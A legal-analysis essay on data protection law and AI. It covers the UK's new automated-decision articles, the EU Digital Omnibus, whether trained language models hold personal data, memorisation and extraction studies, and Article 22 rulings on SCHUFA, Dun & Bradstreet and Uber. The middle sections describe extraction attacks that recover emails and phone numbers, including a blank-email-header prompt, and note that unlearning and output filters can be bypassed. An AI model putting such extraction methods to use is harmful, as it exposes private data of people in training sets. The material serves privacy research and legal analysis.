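The UK has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect in February 2026.

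Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

Article 22B limits the restriction mainly to decisions based entirely or partly on sensitive data. A controller may make these decisions by solely automated means only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Controllers also may not automate a significant decision if they rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis that covers purposes such as crime prevention and needs no balancing test.

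Other significant decisions no longer need one of the three old grounds. For example, an employer can rely on ordinary legitimate interest to let a learned system reject job applicants, without getting consent or arguing that automation is necessary for a contract. The employer still has to pass the three-step test.

Under Article 22C, the controller must inform people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets the government add to these safeguards by regulations, which Parliament must approve. The government can also specify which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which effects count as significant.

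The British scheme is simpler for a controller as long as it knows what its system uses. An employer's system might never receive health data but learn to mark down applicants with career gaps, some of which result from illness. If the system in effect infers illness, the employer may have moved from Article 22C to the much stricter Article 22B without noticing. So the reform makes learned systems easier to use, but it also makes it more important to know what they do with data.

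### Objections and replies

The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has sharply criticised the Council's position. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the position would automatically make processing in the context of AI lawful, so companies could use decades of chats and social media posts, including data about people who were never their customers. It says the references to Articles 21 and 24 add nothing, since both articles would apply anyway.

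The claim that such processing would automatically be lawful goes too far. Cornelißen and Rudl both describe a provision that still depends on Article 6, and a controller that fails the balancing test does not satisfy that article. The group is largely right about the references, at least for processing based on legitimate interest. It also has reason to fear that a company will assume an express mention of AI settles the balancing test, and that a busy authority will accept this.

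Supporters reply that the provision mostly confirms what companies already do and what the EDPB already accepts. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* similarly concludes that Article 88c "clarifies, but it does not transform". This reply is reassuring about privacy but weakens the economic case, because a provision that changes nothing would probably do little for European AI. If it does change the outcome of the balancing test, it lowers protection, which the Commission promised not to do.

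A clear rule can help a company that was always entitled to train its model but could not be sure of it, particularly a small company, which a mistake would harm most. But this benefit depends on the rule being clear, and the June draft allowed developers to rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate", which leaves their lawyers to work out most of the hard questions.

In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Robin Berjon, an independent expert on technology policy, doubts that small companies would gain at all. He argues that the Commission's AI provisions create new uncertainty that large companies can manage and small ones cannot, and that they favour the mostly non-European firms that already hold the most data. By his account, the Commission expects all its omnibus packages together to save less than €12 billion a year in administrative costs, about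 0.07% of the EU's GDP. Supporters could fairly answer that this figure excludes the value of products that companies would otherwise not build. Nobody has a good estimate of that value, and the Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment.

The EDPB and the EDPS are less opposed to the AI provisions than noyb is. They accept legitimate interest as a basis for developing AI but want stronger safeguards. According to a summary by the analytics company SealMetrics, their main concerns are large-scale web scraping, protection for children and a right to object that works in practice. The right to object is a problem for every version of the text, because an objection made after training may come too late to have much effect.

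### Which duties of control would remain

Most of the duties would remain under the Omnibus, which would mainly change the conditions under which a controller may start processing. It would not repeal the principles in Article 5 or the duties to demonstrate compliance, take appropriate measures, build in data protection and keep data secure. Article 88bis refers expressly to Article 24. Under the June draft, a controller relying on legitimate interest for AI must still meet all the GDPR's other requirements. The clinic with the overreaching agent would therefore be in almost the same position as before. The UK has also kept these duties.

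One of the Commission's recitals makes slightly more allowance for unpredictability. Its list of factors in the balancing test includes measures against regurgitation of training data, leaks and "other intended or foreseeable actions". A developer might argue that it need not have guarded against actions nobody could foresee. That would help it show that it had a legal basis, but Articles 24 and 32 would still require it to review its measures once such an action had occurred.

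The June draft would even add a duty, by extending data protection by design and by default to processors, within the limits of their own obligations. A software company that runs a hospital's letter-writing agent would then have to build the agent with data protection in mind, whether or not the hospital had the bargaining power to demand it. This partly answers the mismatch view, though the duty would still not cover a developer that is neither controller nor processor.

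Outsiders would find it harder to check whether a controller has kept control. Controllers must currently report a personal data breach to their authority unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the Council's position, they would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. They could also more easily refuse unfounded or excessive requests from people to see their data. The hospital would probably still have to report a letter that revealed a relative's Huntington's disease to an employer, but probably not repeated misdirected appointment reminders, even though these might be the first sign that an agent is confusing patients. It would have to record those errors in its own files, which the authority would see only if it asked.

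## Whether a trained model still holds personal data, and whether it can be corrected or removed

Suppose a hospital downloads a language model that a developer trained on text from the web, and saves the file on its own server. If the file contains personal data, the hospital is processing that data even before anyone uses the model, because storage counts as processing. The hospital needs a legal basis and must keep the file secure. People whose data is in the file can ask the hospital to show, correct or erase it, even if they have no other connection to the hospital. Anyone else who takes a copy has the same duties. If the file contains no personal data, the hospital's duties begin with the first prompt and cover only the system's inputs and outputs.

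### The Hamburg thesis

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a 2024 discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, makes the best-known argument that the file contains no personal data. Before training, software cuts text into tokens, fragments usually smaller than a word, and converts them into numbers. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which token is likely to follow which. The model keeps, for example, the tendency of "ller" to follow "Mü" more often than "he" does, but not the sentence itself. The Hamburg Commissioner regards this tendency as a pattern in the German language, not as information about Mia Müller. The CJEU has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers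 as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or their property.

The argument that a model holds no personal data because individual tokens carry no information about anyone seems to apply equally to an ordinary text file, whose individual letters carry none either. The information is in the order of the letters, and a model's parameters can preserve an order by making one continuation far more likely than the rest. The Hamburg Commissioner rejects a comparison with encryption because no key restores all the training data. That is true, but a model can still hold some of the data when the rest cannot be recovered.

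The paper therefore also responds to experiments in which models reproduced their training data. It argues that a match may be a coincidence, that extracting data takes expertise and money, and that checking the result takes access to the training data, which developers rarely publish. It adds that some attacks may be illegal in Germany. Under the CJEU's case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort, and the Hamburg Commissioner doubts that such attacks meet this test.

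On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not for the model inside it. The Hamburg Commissioner nevertheless advises organisations that run a model themselves to install filters against extraction.

The thesis had a mixed reception. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who had proposed a law on personal information in AI models, found it "fascinating" that anyone would defend the thesis. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

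### The EDPB's test for anonymity

The Irish authority asked the EDPB to settle the matter, and the EDPB issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) in response. It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A model designed to provide personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and its mathematical form makes no difference if someone can extract the information.

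A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used to train it, the likelihood of someone obtaining that data from the model is insignificant. This applies both to extracting the data directly and to obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. A model that only a hospital's employees can access may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download.

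A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim. Authorities should examine which sources it chose, what personal data it filtered out and whether its training method limits memorisation. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. Authorities should also look for audits, code reviews and reports of tests against known attacks, including who ran the tests and when. The EDPB warns that a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If the documents do not convince an authority, it can find that the developer breached the accountability principle. The developer therefore bears the risk that nobody knows what its model retains, much as it would under the strict view.

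Apart from the argument about tokens, the two bodies apply the same legal test of reasonable means. Much of their disagreement is about how easily someone can extract personal data from a model.

### How a model memorises a text

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This mostly produces general patterns of language, but the parameters can also give a very high probability to one exact string, such as somebody's email address.

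The probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If an address has six tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the model produces it in about 53% of its attempts (0.9^6). If each token has a probability of only 0.32, the figure falls to about 0.1%.

A model that reproduces a text in only 0.1% of samples may still leak it, because people can ask more than once. If one sample reproduces the text with probability q, then n independent samples reproduce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.001, that is about 63% for 1,000 samples and more than 99% for 5,000.

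A developer that tries each prompt once, or has the model always pick the most likely token, will probably miss such an address. Even after a thousand samples without a leak, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below about 0.3%. Whether the likelihood of a leak is "insignificant" therefore depends on how many attempts an authority considers reasonably likely, and the EDPB gives no number. A company that hosts a model can limit each user's attempts, but someone with a downloaded copy can keep trying indefinitely.

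### What extraction experiments have found

The Hamburg paper describes extraction as difficult and mainly associates it with fine-tuned models. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Privacy of LLMs* that it can be quite easy without fine-tuning. They tested seven open models trained on a collection that includes emails from the energy company Enron. Across 63 runs, each sending 5,000 prompts to one model, they recovered 1,843 email addresses and 1,091 phone numbers that appeared in the training data. One type of prompt, which anybody could send, was an email header with every field left blank. It drew an average of 374 such addresses per run from the largest model, GPT-J-6B.

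Other results from the same experiment support the Hamburg position. About 98% of the 86,689 Enron addresses never appeared in any run. Most of the generated strings that looked like addresses were not in the Enron data. In the blank-header runs, only 7.5% of GPT-J-6B's matched an Enron address. Someone without the training data would have had to check thousands of addresses to find the real ones.

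Some people's risk also differs greatly from the average. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, but 1,191 of the 4,422 (about 27%) that occurred at least 50 times. Under the EDPB's test, a developer cannot offset the high rate in the second group against the low rate in the first. Removing duplicates before training should help, but perhaps less when an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own documents. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition explained less than 24% of the variance in which personal data a fine-tuned model memorised.

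An attacker who already has part of the original text can extract more personal data. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026), Nazare, Profico and colleagues gave seven models the 200 tokens that preceded an item of personal data on a web page. GPT-J-6B completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses (15%) and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers (17%). Qwen2.5 7B, a newer multilingual model, completed 7% of the email addresses and 10% of the phone numbers. When the researchers translated the prompts into four other languages, Qwen2.5 7B produced 59% to 69% as many correct email addresses as with the English prompts, so a developer that tests only in English may underestimate the risk.

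A model can also produce correct personal data by guessing from the prompt. If a prompt mentions Anna Berg and her employer, a model may guess that her email address is anna.berg at the company's domain. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between prompt and answer as the length of the longest string they shared, divided by the length of the answer. Across 32 languages, the largest of their three models reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap was 90% for the email addresses it got right and 50% for the others. When they excluded prompts with an overlap of half or more, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated memorisation.

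Guessing from names can't explain all the correct answers. When Nazare and colleagues reworded their English prompts but kept the general meaning, the number of correct email addresses and Twitter handles fell to between a quarter and a third of what it had been. The rewording should have had less effect on a model that was only guessing. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests this more directly on a model that fills in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. After fine-tuning on Enron emails, the model reproduced up to 6.33% of the addresses in them, but only 0.11% of the addresses in Enron emails it had not seen. If it had been guessing, the two rates should have been similar.

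Models do memorise some training data, though the risk is probably small for most people. The experiments mostly used fairly small open models from 2021 to 2024, and the rates they found may not hold for today's largest systems. Whether a model memorised a fact or guessed it also matters less to the EDPB than to the Hamburg Commissioner, because the EDPB asks whether a model's outputs relate to people in the training data, and a correct guess about one of those people also relates to them.

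The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between the two that fits this evidence well. It considers that a model contains only the small amount of personal data it has memorised, and that the prompt gives access to that data. The hospital's file would then hold data about only some people, and nobody can list who they are.

### When the developer trained the model unlawfully

The disagreement has large consequences if a developer had no legal basis for using people's data. The Hamburg Commissioner holds that only the developer broke the law and that others may use the model. The EDPB distinguishes three scenarios.

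In the first scenario, the model retains personal data and the developer itself uses the model. Authorities must decide case by case how far the original violation affects that use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test. If an authority orders the developer to delete the data, the developer cannot keep using them.

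In the second scenario, another organisation, such as the hospital, uses a model that retains personal data. The hospital must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and it should check more thoroughly if its own use is risky. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law. An authority can take this declaration into account but need not treat it as conclusive. A small clinic may have little evidence apart from the developer's assurances and press reports.

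In the third scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, although it does apply to any new personal data that users enter. This gives developers a good reason to prevent memorisation. But a developer could also take people's data unlawfully, anonymise the model thoroughly and offer it to customers, who may use it without worrying about its origins, although authorities can still punish the developer for the training.

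Supervisory authorities can order a developer to erase the dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate. The EDPB lets them consider technical and financial feasibility, and whether retraining would be enough. This softens the taskforce's earlier statement that technical impossibility is no excuse. A developer that cannot comply has still broken the law, but the difficulty may affect what an authority orders it to do.

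### False statements about people

A model can also produce personal data that it never received. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to the complaint, OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date, and it did not disclose where the date came from. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI could only block certain prompts.

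The second complaint is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened. In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to the Norwegian authority, relying on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop producing such results.

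Neither complaint has led to a published decision. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to settle the case before it, then concluded that the case was not its alone to handle, and by January 2025 the file had reached a complaints unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission. That case was still pending in late 2025. The Irish authority also took over the Holmen case in June 2025, and noyb listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

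Everyone in the dispute over whether parameters hold personal data would agree that the story about Holmen is personal data once it appears on a screen. The Hamburg Commissioner accepts that a person can have a chatbot's false output about her corrected, but maintains that the accuracy principle does not apply to the model itself. An authority that followed this view could grant noyb's first request but would struggle with the second. The EDPB recognises that people may extract inaccurate as well as accurate personal data from a model, which gives noyb a better argument for changing the model.

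Even so, the model may contain no false record to correct. It may have assembled the story from common features of crime reports, and another answer to the same question might have called Holmen a footballer. If the murder story appears in one answer in a thousand, an investigator who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report memorised data and the circumstances in which they saw it, so that the developer can reproduce the problem. Such reports would also help with false statements.

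According to heise online, ChatGPT no longer produces the story, and noyb attributes the change to ChatGPT's ability to search the web. A system that finds a current page about a person is less likely to generate a false biography, but the same model without web access might still do so.

### Why correction and erasure are difficult

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 17 gives them a right to erasure in certain cases, for example if the controller processed the data unlawfully. The controller normally has one month to respond, which can be extended by two more. A search engine can meet such a deadline because it can delete an entry from its index. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that Google received an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove links. But a language model spreads what it has learned about a person over many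 parameters, which also serve other purposes.

The first difficulty is establishing whether a model holds any personal data to erase. Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people with entries in Wikidata, an open database, half of them well known and half less so. A model passed if it gave a true statement about someone, such as their occupation or birthplace, a higher probability than each of 100 false alternatives. The test corrected for the probability the model would give the same statement about people in general or people with similar names. One version of Llama 3.1 passed in about 39% of cases for the well-known group and 22% for the less-known group, averaged over eleven wordings of each statement. Counting a fact as memorised if any one wording succeeded raised the result for well-known people above 80%. Whether someone has a right to erasure could therefore depend on which standard an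 authority uses.

Ordinary people cannot run such tests without help. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a tool for running them and tried it with EU residents, using eight models. Such a tool could help people make specific requests, but different people can share a name, so a developer that erases everything about one Mia Müller may also remove true and useful information about another.

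### Filters, retraining and unlearning

An output filter checks a system's answers and blocks or rewrites those that contain unwanted information. It is inexpensive, works immediately and leaves the model unchanged, but it tends to be crude. If OpenAI blocked every birth date after Schrems's name, it would also suppress the correct one. A user may get round a filter by misspelling a name or asking in another language. The developer must also keep a list of the facts it wants to suppress, which is a further collection of personal data. Anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter.

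The most thorough remedy is to remove the person's data from the training set and train the model again from the beginning. This is extremely expensive for a large model, though a developer could collect requests for three months and retrain once for all of them. It could also divide the data into, say, 20 parts from the start and train a separate component on each, so that a request would require retraining only one component. That may make the model worse, and it is possible only if the developer planned for erasure before training, as Article 25 arguably requires. Retraining would not necessarily help Holmen, since no document about the murders existed for OpenAI to remove.

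Machine unlearning is meant to have the same effect as retraining a model without the unwanted data, but with much less computation. In one method, the developer trains the existing model further so that it becomes worse at predicting the unwanted text but remains good at everything else. In another, the developer looks for the parameters most involved in recalling a fact and changes them. In a third, the developer trains a new model to imitate the old one on everything except the unwanted text.

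Staufer, reviewing earlier experiments, reports that attackers can often recover information after unlearning, either with prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards or by training the model a little further. It is also hard to confirm that a fact is gone, because a model can connect it with many others. Nazare and colleagues cite an experiment in which facts that researchers had removed in English typically survived in Spanish or Chinese. They add that hardly anyone has tested whether this also happens with contact details and similar personal data. A determined person may therefore still be able to retrieve somebody's address after unlearning, even if the model no longer reveals it in ordinary use.

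Whether these measures satisfy the law depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. If it does not, a reliable output filter is probably enough, because only the output can infringe anyone's rights. If it does, a filter only hides data that the controller has to erase. The EDPB lists filters and unlearning among the extra measures that can help a developer pass the balancing test for legitimate interest, but it does not say that either fulfils a request for erasure. It also requires authorities to consider direct access to the model when they assess anonymity, and an output filter does not protect against such access.

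Unlearning could in principle satisfy a request for erasure. If the EDPB's test for anonymity also applies to a single person, a developer would have to show that nobody could recover that person's data by means they were reasonably likely to use. This is hard to show with present methods, at least for a model that anyone can download and train further. Retraining without the data is the safest response, but an authority may find it disproportionate for one birth date.

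Under the Digital Omnibus, a filter would sometimes be enough for sensitive data that ended up in a model despite the developer's precautions. It would be odd for the rules on ordinary data to remain stricter, as developers would no doubt argue.

None of these remedies changes copies already in use. Article 19 requires a controller to tell recipients when it has corrected or erased data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that published its model for anyone to download may not know who the recipients are, and the hospital could still be running the old version years later.

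## Whether people still take the decisions: Article 22 in the courts

Article 22 of the GDPR was written for people affected by a decision, such as those refused a loan by a bank or locked out of the app they work through, who want to know who made it and whether anyone will reconsider. Most of the other duties concern the data a system uses, while this one concerns the conclusions drawn about a person.

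### What brings a decision under Article 22

Article 22(1) applies only to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The clinic's agent that opened a patient's whole record made no decision about her, so Article 22 does not apply, however serious the overreach. It would apply if an agent refused her an operation without any doctor looking at the case.

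Whether Article 22 applies does not depend on how predictable the system is. It covers a fixed formula that a clerk could work out on paper as much as a model that nobody understands. Unpredictability matters later, when the controller has to explain the result.

A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception for contracts, legal authorisation or explicit consent applies. The controller must then tell people that it uses automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Recital 71, such decisions should not concern children.

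Article 22 does not apply if an employee takes a real part in a decision before it is made. If the system decides alone under the contract or consent exception, an employee must be available afterwards to reconsider the case on request. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has to pay for a reviewer in every case, and may be tempted to hire people who only click "confirm".

### A score that banks nearly always follow

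The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), which lawyers call *SCHUFA* after the private German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions.

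The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scores were automatic or that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023), but it was less clear that a score is a decision.

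The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases if the score is too low. A score with such a determining role significantly affects the consumer, even if a bank employee formally makes the final decision.

The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone took a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. This separation of knowledge from responsibility is the problem described in the mismatch view, and here the CJEU remedied it within existing law by placing the duty on SCHUFA, which knows how the score was calculated.

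The remedy is awkward because it makes SCHUFA's duties depend on what its customers' loan officers do, which SCHUFA can find out only by asking. Suppose it sells the same score to two banks, one of which refuses 98% of applicants below the threshold and the other 55%. The score is probably a decision only when it goes to the first bank. The CJEU gave no percentage at which a recipient starts to draw strongly on a score. An accurate score is also more likely to count as a decision than an inaccurate one, because banks have more reason to follow it.

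The same reasoning could also apply to systems that only prepare a human decision. If an AI agent reads 400 job applications and passes 20 to a recruiter, who interviews all 20 and chooses carefully, a person has decided whom to hire. But no person has considered the other 380 applicants, and the agent's selection was final for them. It is hard to call that selection merely preparatory under the CJEU's reasoning.

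SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought only one provision of German law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and it had serious doubts about that provision, which regulates the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision could authorise the scoring, but set conditions for any national law that authorises such decisions. The law must require suitable statistical methods, measures to minimise errors and protection against discrimination. It must also respect the GDPR's general principles and may not fix the outcome of the balancing test for legitimate interest in advance.

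### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had arrived at the assessment. The company told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit.

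An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already given CK the information it had to give her. CK sued again, and the case reached the CJEU, which decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025, more than five years after the first ruling.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h), part of the right of access, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was reached and of its result. Scholars had argued about this for years, because the GDPR mentions an explanation only in a recital. The court reasoned that people need the explanation to contest a decision effectively. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, makes the same connection.

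The controller must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the company assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The CJEU's approach requires less material, but sending a file is less likely to satisfy it.

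For profiling of this kind, the CJEU suggested that a court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU also said that complexity does not relieve a controller of its duty to explain. If Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK a bad risk while sending her a good score, it had to explain the difference.

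The CJEU has held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. SCHUFA could not now refuse OQ an explanation merely by invoking secrecy. But she might still never see the weights, and would then have to trust that the authority or court had understood them.

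In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company for violating this right. The company had automatically rejected credit-card applications from customers with good credit ratings and had not properly explained why when they asked.

### Explaining a simple refusal

Suppose a lender calculates a score as 600 + 2 × (months at the current address) − 40 × (missed payments), and lends automatically to anyone who scores at least 650. An applicant has lived at her address for 12 months and has missed one payment. Her score is 600 + 24 − 40 = 584, so the lender refuses her the loan.

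A good explanation would tell her that the lender used those two facts, and that her time at the address added 24 points while the missed payment took away 40. It could add that she would have passed with 45 months at the address (600 + 90 − 40 = 650), or with 25 months and no missed payment (600 + 50 = 650). Most people could follow this without seeing the formula.

She can also see from it what is worth contesting. Perhaps the lender has her moving date wrong and she has really been there for 26 months. Correcting that alone would raise her score to 612, which is still too low. If she can also show that the missed payment belonged to someone with a similar name, she reaches 652 and passes. If the lender had told her only that she needed 45 months, that would have been true, but she might never have learned that a missed payment was on file.

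### Explaining a complex one

The lender in the example may have many true statements of this kind to choose from. A model with 100 inputs has 166,750 different sets of one, two or three inputs that the lender could in principle vary. Many will produce no useful statement, but there may still be thousands of ways in which the applicant would have passed. Somebody has to choose which ones to tell her, and a lender would naturally prefer those that sound fair. It would rather write "you needed a longer credit history" than "you needed a different postcode", though both may be correct.

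The statements may also stop being true. If the lender retrains its model and each month at an address becomes worth 1.5 points instead of 2, the applicant needs 60 months. If she reapplies at 45 months, as the letter suggested, she scores 627.5 and the lender refuses her again, even though both letters were correct when the lender sent them.

Other statements mislead because they change one fact and assume the rest stay the same. In 33 months the applicant will also be older, with a different income and perhaps another loan, and a complex model may combine these facts in ways that cancel the benefit of staying put. A language model's answers vary between runs, so a changed application might pass only seven times out of ten. If the lender asks why the application was refused, the model will readily produce a reason, but that reason is newly generated text and may have little to do with what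 caused the refusal.

The judgment seems to allow much of this. The CJEU did not require every counterfactual statement or a promise about future applications. A lender could probably comply by naming the data that mattered most, adding a few well-chosen counterfactual statements and making clear that they describe the model as it was on a particular date. Any concise explanation has to be selective and simplified.

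An explanation that does not match what happened is not enough, because the controller must describe the principles it "actually applied". A lender that takes its reasons from a simpler model, built to imitate the one it used, can meet this requirement only if the imitation is accurate for the applicant in question. If nobody can establish what produced the result, the lender cannot give a lawful explanation. The proportionate view offers little help, because the right of access makes no allowance for cost or the state of the art. Article 12 refers to "appropriate measures" to inform people, but the CJEU cited that article and still refused to accept complexity as an excuse. So the strict view's conclusion looks right for decisions under Article 22, and a lender that cannot explain its model should not use it to make them.

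### The risk team in Kraków

The right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions, so companies have a reason to show that a person took part. Uber tried to show this before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled on three linked cases in April 2023. Drivers from London, supported by their union, had sued Uber and a competitor, Ola. Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that one case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud.

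According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, Uber notified the drivers that they had broken its terms, but nobody from the company spoke to them or heard their side. Uber argued that its software only flagged possible fraud and that a risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. The lower court had accepted that the team made a difference, but the Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown its work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court could not identify any case in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

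Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, describes this as a rejection of Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop". Uber lost because it could not prove what its reviewers in Kraków did, and human review is of little legal use to a company that has no record of it. The judges did not find that the team was incompetent or that it had got these cases wrong.

Under guidelines the EDPB has adopted, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, not just be present, as Metikoš (2023) explains in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, also stresses the power to change the outcome, and adds that three of the four drivers succeeded with their requests for information.

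In the case against Ola, the drivers asked about less dramatic uses of data, including, according to WageIndicator, a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated journeys. The Court of Appeal largely granted the requests in the three cases. It required the companies to disclose the factors they had taken into account and their relative weight, at an aggregated level, so that drivers could understand the reasons for decisions. It accepted that some details might be trade secrets but not that the companies could therefore withhold everything. The CJEU took a very similar position two years later.

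Uber did not immediately give the drivers their information after they won. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, a court ordered Uber in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not complied.

Metikoš welcomes most of the rulings but criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The wording of Article 15 is ambiguous, and the Austrian authority had granted an explanation in 2020 without requiring full automation. On the Amsterdam reading, a bank that adds a competent loan officer no longer has to explain its model under Article 15(1)(h), even if the officer follows the model nearly every time. *SCHUFA* closes part of this gap where another company supplies the score. It is less certain that a court would treat the scoring and decision-making departments of a single bank separately. The EU's AI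 Act has since added a separate right to an explanation for many decisions that people take with the help of high-risk systems.

### Software that suspends workers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which concern incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber also told drivers too little about this. It has since stopped the violations and appealed.

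The Amsterdam judges had to decide whether the Kraków reviewers' work counted as human intervention, but the Dutch authority found that no one had reviewed these deactivations. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that received the complaints, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that an appeal would test this factual dispute. Uber says mainly that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, such as apparently needless detours, were usually brief. This argument concerns the third condition, whether the effect was significant. A driver blocked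 for twenty minutes has lost perhaps one fare, while one blocked for a fortnight may be unable to pay the rent. But the software suspends drivers without any information about how soon a person will lift the suspension.

The company also emphasises that drivers can contest a suspension. Article 22 requires this kind of safeguard after a permitted automated decision, but it does not make an unpermitted one lawful. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, insisted that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

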